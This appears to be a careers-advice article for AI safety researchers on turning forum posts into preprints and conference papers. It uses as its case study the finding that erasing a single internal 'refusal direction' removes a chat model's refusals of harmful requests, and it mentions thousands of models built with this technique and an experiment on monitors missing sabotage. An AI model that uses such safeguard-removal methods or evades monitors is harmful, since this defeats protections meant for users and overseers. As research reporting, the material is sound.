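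Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety research organisation Apollo Research, published several interpretability posts on LessWrong around the time of his MATS project in winter 2022–23. But he had already done a PhD in machine learning, so he didn't need them to show that he could do research. He credits MATS mainly with letting Apollo's founders get to know and trust one another.

The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months and aims at a public result such as a paper. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, that over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and that over 35% of past fellows joined the company full-time. Applicants need no PhD, machine learning experience or published papers. In April 2026, the program paid $3,850 a week in the US, required fellows to have the right to work in the US, the UK or Canada, and could not sponsor visas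 (Anthropic, 2026). MATS is therefore the easier choice for many people elsewhere. The job figures have the same selection problem as MATS's, but a company that has watched someone work for four months has less need for conference papers as evidence of their ability.

Members of ASAT at Google DeepMind also supervise outsiders, partly through MATS. In a year they supervised roughly 50 people, who produced about 25 papers, so no more than about half could have been first authors unless many shared first place. Rohin Shah tends to recommend supervising outsiders when a team member wants to do important work that doesn't depend on Google DeepMind's models or computing power. A newcomer's project is more likely to suit this kind of supervision if it can run on public models.

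### A worked example

Suppose that in early December 2026 a software engineer has a well-received LessWrong post about an experiment in which an AI monitor fails to notice one kind of sabotage by a small open model. Commenters want to know whether larger models behave the same way. The engineer could apply for jobs with the post as it is, turn it into a preprint, or submit it to a workshop or a main conference.

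Deadlines limit the choice of conference. ICLR 2027 closed to main conference papers on 25 September, according to its call for papers. Researchers can still submit to its workshops, for which ICLR suggests a deadline of 1 February and requires organisers to notify authors by 26 February. ICML's *Forty-Fourth International Conference on Machine Learning* lists an unconfirmed abstract deadline of 14 January. In 2026, ICML's full papers were due five days after abstracts, and authors learned the decisions on 30 April, according to AI Scholar's conference listing, *ICML 2026*. The NeurIPS dates below assume the 2026 schedule repeats, and the amounts of full-time work are guesses.

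| Option | Work | Deadline | Answer | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply with the post | 2 days | Set by each employer | Often 2 months or more | Varies |
| Preprint | 3 weeks | None | No review | Not applicable |
| ICLR 2027 workshop | 4 weeks | About 1 February | By 26 February | Varies by workshop |
| ICML 2027 | 3 months | Abstract 14 January, unconfirmed | About the end of April | About 27% in 2026 |
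| NeurIPS 2027 | 3 months | Early May | Late September | 24.5% in 2025 |

ICML's deadline is less than six weeks away, so it is realistic only if the engineer has already run the experiments on larger models. NeurIPS leaves enough time to run them. If the paper has a 25% chance of acceptance each round and the engineer resubmits it after a rejection, it has a 44% chance (1 − 0.75²) of being accepted within two rounds and a 58% chance (1 − 0.75³) within three. If the engineer starts with NeurIPS, then tries ICLR and ICML, the third decision would come around spring 2028.

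These figures assume that the rounds are independent, but they aren't. A rejection is some evidence that the paper is weak, and the next reviewers may see the same weakness. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the second committee accepted only about 15% of the papers that the first had rejected. With a 25% chance of acceptance in the first round and 15% after a rejection, the chance over two rounds is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.15, or 36%. A third round would raise it to 46% at most, because a paper rejected twice is probably weaker still.

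Revision can improve those odds, but there is little time for it between one conference's decisions and the next one's deadline. In 2026 ICML announced its decisions six days before the NeurIPS deadline. NeurIPS planned to announce its decisions one day before ICLR's paper deadline and six days after ICLR's abstract deadline. Authors can start revising before the decision because they see the reviews earlier. A safety result may also go out of date before the paper is accepted, particularly if it concerns one generation of models.

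The engineer also has to consider how much an acceptance would help. Suppose an application to a team that doesn't require papers has a 5% chance of leading to an offer, and an accepted paper would double that to 10%. These numbers are invented for illustration. Three months of work then gives a 25% chance of gaining five percentage points, or 1.25 points on average. Spending two days applying to one more such team adds nearly five. The difference is smaller for someone who expects to apply for many jobs, because a paper helps with every later application. An unaccepted paper is also worth something as a preprint. If a job lists publication as a minimum qualification, extra applications without a paper may add almost nothing.

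The engineer should probably apply now to teams that don't require papers, apply to MATS when applications open, and write a short version of the paper for an ICLR workshop. The same draft can serve as a preprint. Most workshops let authors submit a fuller version to a conference later, though the engineer should check the rules of both. By 26 February the engineer will have the workshop's decision, and perhaps useful reviews and a reply from an employer. That leaves about ten weeks before the NeurIPS deadline to decide whether the larger paper is worth writing.

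The main conference would be a better choice from the start if the engineer wants a job that requires a publication, or has a co-author who regularly gets papers accepted and can judge this one's chances. If the co-author's honest estimate is 40% per round, the chance of acceptance over two independent rounds would be 64%, but at 10% per round it would be only 19%. Someone who already has most of the experiments, or is a student with time set aside for research, also gives up much less to write the paper.

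Most American PhD programmes take applications around December, so a paper started now will come too late for entry in 2027. The workshop, ICML and NeurIPS decisions should all arrive before the next round.

The case for writing a paper is weaker if the idea is conceptual and has no experiment or proof to support it, or if the new experiments need more computing power than the engineer can afford. It is weakest when a suitable job is open now, because hiring may close long before September, and an engineer who gets the job can still write the paper there, with better models and colleagues who have written papers before.

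## Turning a forum post into a conference paper

Much of the work of turning a forum post into a paper is running new experiments, because reviewers expect more evidence than forum readers do. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) turned a forum post into *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a paper on why chat models decline harmful requests. They found that a single pattern of internal activity, which they called a direction, controlled refusal in each model they tested. Erasing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse even harmless ones.

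Arditi and colleagues published a forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, on 27 April 2024, based on a project that Neel Nanda and Wes Gurnee supervised in MATS's winter 2023–24 programme. They put a preprint on arXiv on 17 June and revised it in July and October. A version also appeared at an ICML 2024 workshop, and NeurIPS accepted the paper for its main programme that year. Most authors should expect to take longer than the team's seven weeks from post to preprint, because the team had two experienced supervisors and was already planning the paper when it posted.

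### Claims and evidence

The author's first job is to reduce the post to between one and three specific claims. Nanda, who has supervised more than 20 papers, writes in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* that readers rarely remember more than a few sentences, so everything else should support those claims or move to an appendix. The author also has to decide how strong each claim should be. One trustworthy example is enough to show that some model does something, but showing that models generally do it takes evidence from many models and settings. The author can test whether the claims are clear by explaining the work to a colleague and asking them to repeat it. If the colleague repeats a different claim or too many claims, it's too early to write.

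A paper's main claim may not be the one the project set out to establish. Arditi and colleagues first looked for a "refusal circuit", the components inside a model that produce a refusal. They found a rough outline but learned little from it, so they built the paper on Arditi's fallback idea. Nanda didn't think the result was a big deal, because he already assumed that models represent most concepts as single directions. The paper became his most cited MATS paper, with more than 400 citations, and he thinks its practical application was a large part of the reason.

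Next, the author checks which claims are new. Nanda suggests using a language model to search the literature quickly, though he considers reading the papers much better. The author should be able to say in one sentence how the work differs from the closest earlier paper. If that sentence is hard to write, the author can narrow the claim, do a larger and more careful replication, or give up on the conference. Nanda values replications and negative results but warns that many reviewers don't.

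The refusal team's post originally had no section on related work, and an author of a 2023 paper objected in the comments that an experiment in that paper had already shown the same thing. The team added the section the next day. They acknowledged that the earlier work overlapped significantly with their result on causing refusals, but pointed out that it did not report results on bypassing them. It was much better for them to get this objection in the comments than from a reviewer, who might simply have rejected the paper.

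The author then decides which experiments will support the claims. A new method has to be compared with a baseline, an existing method that it should beat. Nanda says that authors often show only that their method works, when the reader wants to know whether it works better than the alternatives. He also warns against spending weeks improving the new method and very little time on the baseline. If the method has several new parts, the author also needs to run ablations, removing one part at a time to see which parts matter.

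Nanda recommends a stricter threshold than the usual p < 0.05 for claims that depend on a statistical test. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. He cites 103 attempts to replicate psychology findings, in which 74% of findings with p-values of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. He is sceptical of p-values above 0.001 in exploratory work, where the author might have tested many hypotheses.

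Forum comments can help with this choice. One reader of the refusal post doubted that the technique was better than well-tuned alternatives such as fine-tuning (training the model further on chosen examples). Nanda replied that he would want more benchmarking before claiming too confidently that it was cheaper. Another reader asked whether the altered models were still as good at other tasks, and Arditi said the team planned to measure this for the paper. The later versions addressed both points.

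| | Forum post | Preprint and conference paper |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 10, from four families | 13, from five families |
| Main tests | 100 harmful and 128 harmless requests | Also a comparison with earlier methods on 159 test items |
| Other abilities | Not measured | Measured on standard benchmarks |
| Attacks that add text to a request | Left for later | An analysis of how they suppress the refusal direction |
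| Comparison with fine-tuning | Described as simpler and cheaper | "simpler and more efficient", in the NeurIPS abstract |
| Authors | Five | Seven |

The central finding didn't change between versions. The team worked instead on making it harder to dismiss, and an author with a limited budget should do the same. An experiment that could disprove the main claim is more useful than several that repeat the result in slightly different settings.

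### Motivation and drafting

Many forum posts assume that the reader already worries about losing control of AI. A machine learning reviewer may not, and should still be able to see why the result is interesting. The argument in the refusal paper's abstract doesn't depend on any view about superintelligence. It begins with something few reviewers would dispute, that developers train chat models both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. It then notes that nobody understands well how refusal works, gives the finding, and ends with what the finding means for current safety training.

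An author can test the paper's motivation by showing the introduction to a machine learning researcher who doesn't work on safety. If the reader asks what "deceptive alignment" is, or why anyone would expect it, the author can define the term, replace it with a description of the behaviour, or cut it. The longer argument about catastrophic risk can stay in the original post. Authors don't need to hide why they did the work, but the paper should be worth reading even for someone who disagrees about the risk.

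Nanda recommends writing the abstract first, then a bullet-point outline, the introduction and a full draft, getting feedback and revising after each stage. He suggests, half-jokingly, spending about equal time on the abstract, the introduction, the figures and everything else, because far more people read the first three. He advises switching from research to writing a month before the deadline if possible.

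Feedback is most useful early, when changing the argument means moving a few bullet points instead of rewriting eight pages. Authors without a mentor can swap drafts with someone else who is writing a paper. Better prose won't help if readers of the outline keep asking what the paper is about.

Authors are especially likely to overclaim at this stage, because they are trying to make the work sound important. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found that the 2024 single-direction account of refusal was incomplete. They compared 11 sets of requests, including some that were ambiguous or beyond the model's abilities, and found that different kinds of refusal had different directions. When they erased the direction for harmful requests, the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the time for several of the other kinds. However, strengthening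 any of the directions had a similar effect on how often the model refused. The 2024 finding still looks sound for harmful requests, but "refusal" in that paper's title covers more than the team had tested.

The team had already written in the post that they didn't know what the directions represented, and that future models might work differently. Nanda says he thinks much more highly of work that admits its limitations, though he isn't sure whether this helps a paper get accepted. A hiring team that knows the field will probably react as he does.

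Nanda advises the people he mentors to do the best science they can for most of the project and adapt the paper for a conference near the end. If that makes the paper worse in places, they can undo those changes in the arXiv version. He accepts that first-author papers at top conferences can help a career considerably, especially the first one or two.

### Before and after submission

Authors should settle the author order when they decide to write the paper. The extra experiments may be done by people who didn't write the post, and someone who only commented on it may end up contributing a lot. Daniel Paleka, acknowledged in the refusal post for conversations and review, became the paper's fourth author. According to the post's contribution statement, Arditi made the initial discovery and wrote most of the text, Arditi and Obeso ran all the experiments in the post, and Gurnee and Nanda gave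 guidance. If two people would each write "first author" on a CV, they need to talk before the deadline, and one solution is to share first authorship.

An existing post also complicates anonymous review. The refusal post and paper have almost identical titles, so any reviewer who searched for the paper's title could find the authors' names. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2024 even though the post and the preprint were public, but conferences may have different rules by 2027.

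The author should therefore read the current call for papers and its linked policies before submitting. They need to find out whether a forum post or workshop paper counts as earlier publication, how to cite their own post without revealing who they are, whether they may promote it during review, and whether the paper may be under review at another conference or journal at the same time. If the rules are unclear on any of this, the author should write to the organisers well before the deadline and keep the reply.

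Authors should also check the call for papers for rules on using AI. Nanda suggests asking a language model for a first draft to get past writer's block, but tells authors not to copy it into the paper. A conference's rules may be stricter, or require authors to disclose how they used AI. Whatever the rules allow, the author should open every reference and check every number against the original results.

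A safety researcher also has to consider misuse, ideally before publishing the post, because a method can't be taken back once it is public. The refusal team knew they were describing a new way to remove a model's safeguards, but published it because people could already do this cheaply by fine-tuning. Nanda later wrote that he had underestimated the demand, as about 5,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have names that refer to an adaptation of the technique. He still thinks such models would have been available anyway and that the benefit to research outweighed the harm.

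The title and abstract can influence who reviews the paper. ICML asked its 2026 reviewers to list their areas of expertise and bid on the submissions they wanted to review. An abstract full of forum terms may put off the reviewers who would understand the experiments best.

When the reviews arrive, the author should separate misunderstandings from real gaps. If a reviewer has misread the main claim, the author should probably revise the text, even if the claim was technically clear. If a reviewer asks for a missing baseline, a small result is usually a better answer than a long defence. An author who disagrees should give the reason and the evidence, and concede whatever is correct. The refusal team did much the same when they added the related work and explained what was still new. Individual reviews are noisy, so one reviewer's complaint may not justify another month of experiments, but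 the same complaint from two independent reviewers probably does.

### Putting the post on arXiv

A preprint takes less work than a conference paper. In August 2022 a LessWrong contributor argued that although most forum posts weren't suitable for arXiv, many could go there with little change. They would then appear in Google Scholar, reach readers outside the alignment community, and collect citations that other people could see. Posting them would also establish who had the idea first. The contributor estimated that submission could take less than an hour if everything went well.

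The people who replied made it sound harder. One author had recorded 89 hours turning a post into a paper, although the post had probably taken less than 20 to write. Some of the 89 hours went on useful additions and some on margins and diagrams. Nanda submitted a crude PDF of a post about how small networks learn arithmetic to arXiv, which rejected it. He then paid someone about $200 to convert the post to LaTeX, the field's standard typesetting system, but arXiv rejected that version too. He later turned the research into a full paper.

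Whether a forum post should go on arXiv depends more on whether a stranger to the forum could use and cite its result than on how long the work took. Another researcher suggested that anything that took less than 300 hours probably shouldn't go on arXiv, which seems too strict. A participant in the same discussion had co-written a paper with more than 50 citations on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people aim for it, and thought that the post behind the paper took much less than 300 hours.

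On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, with no more than three under consideration at once. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Monthly submissions had doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. The limit applies to the submitter, not to every author, according to the science blogger telescoper (2026). Avasthi (2026), who criticises the policy, notes that rejected submissions count towards it.

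Rejected submissions now count toward arXiv's limit of two papers a month, so a badly formatted post that is rejected uses up half the allowance. Few job applicants will want to submit more than two, but a mentor who submits for several students could reach the limit quickly. Revisions are limited separately to one a week, starting after the fifth version. First-time submitters may also need an endorsement from an established arXiv author, so they should check this before promising anyone a date.

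The rule on review and position papers matters more for alignment researchers. A review summarises existing work, and a position paper argues for a view. In computer science, arXiv now requires both to pass peer review elsewhere first. According to The Decoder, arXiv had never officially accepted such papers, but its moderators used to let some through. Ordinary research papers are unaffected. Several of the posts recommended for arXiv in the 2022 argument were long conceptual reports, which moderators might now treat as position papers.

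arXiv also lets authors use AI as a tool, but they are responsible for the result. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors risk a year's suspension if a submission contains unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist. For someone applying for research jobs, that would be a far worse outcome than having no preprint.

### Work that converts badly

A conceptual argument with no experiment or proof is the hardest kind of post to turn into a top-venue paper. Reviewers have little to check, and the author can't answer their doubts with new results. Sometimes the argument implies a prediction that the author can test. For example, a post on why AI monitors are likely to miss slow sabotage could lead to an experiment that compares how often they catch slow and fast sabotage. The experiment strengthens the argument only if some possible result would change the author's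 conclusion.

Surveys of a field, collections of loosely connected observations, and practical advice about getting experiments to work are also poor candidates. Nanda considers such practical advice some of the most valuable knowledge from a project, and suggests putting it in an appendix or an accompanying blog post.

Conceptual work can also be published outside the main conference tracks. After arXiv rejected a long series of posts on AI systems that resemble the brain, the author put it on OSF, another public repository. Philosophical work can go on PhilPapers. A conference may have a separate track for position papers, and a philosophy or policy journal may suit the argument better. None of these is a top-venue paper, although a journal article is enough for some job postings. Leaving a good conceptual post on the forum is also reasonable if the intended employer reads it there.

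### Listing the work on a CV

A CV should state exactly how far the work has got. Arditi, for example, could have listed the refusal project like this as it progressed:

| Stage | CV entry |
|---|---|
| Forum post | "Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction", Alignment Forum, April 2024. First of five authors. |
| Preprint | "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction", arXiv, June 2024. First of seven authors. Under review. |
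| Workshop paper | Same title, ICML 2024 workshop paper. First of seven authors. |
| Conference paper | Same title, NeurIPS 2024, main conference. First of seven authors. |

These are four versions of one project, so they should share one entry on the CV, under the most advanced version, with a link to the post if its comments are worth reading. Listing them separately makes one result look like four, and an interviewer who notices may distrust the rest of the CV.

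"Under review" means only that the author has submitted the paper and is waiting for a decision. Naming the conference adds no evidence of quality, and the author should check that doing so in public doesn't break the conference's anonymity rules. If the conference rejects the paper, the entry goes back to "preprint" until the author resubmits the paper. An unsubmitted draft is "in preparation" and is usually worth listing only if the author can send it on request.

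Forum posts belong under their own heading, such as "Research writing", rather than under "Publications", where a recruiter may expect peer-reviewed work. Two or three good posts are enough. For joint work at any stage, the hiring team learns more from a short note such as "designed and ran the experiments" than from the applicant's place in the author list.
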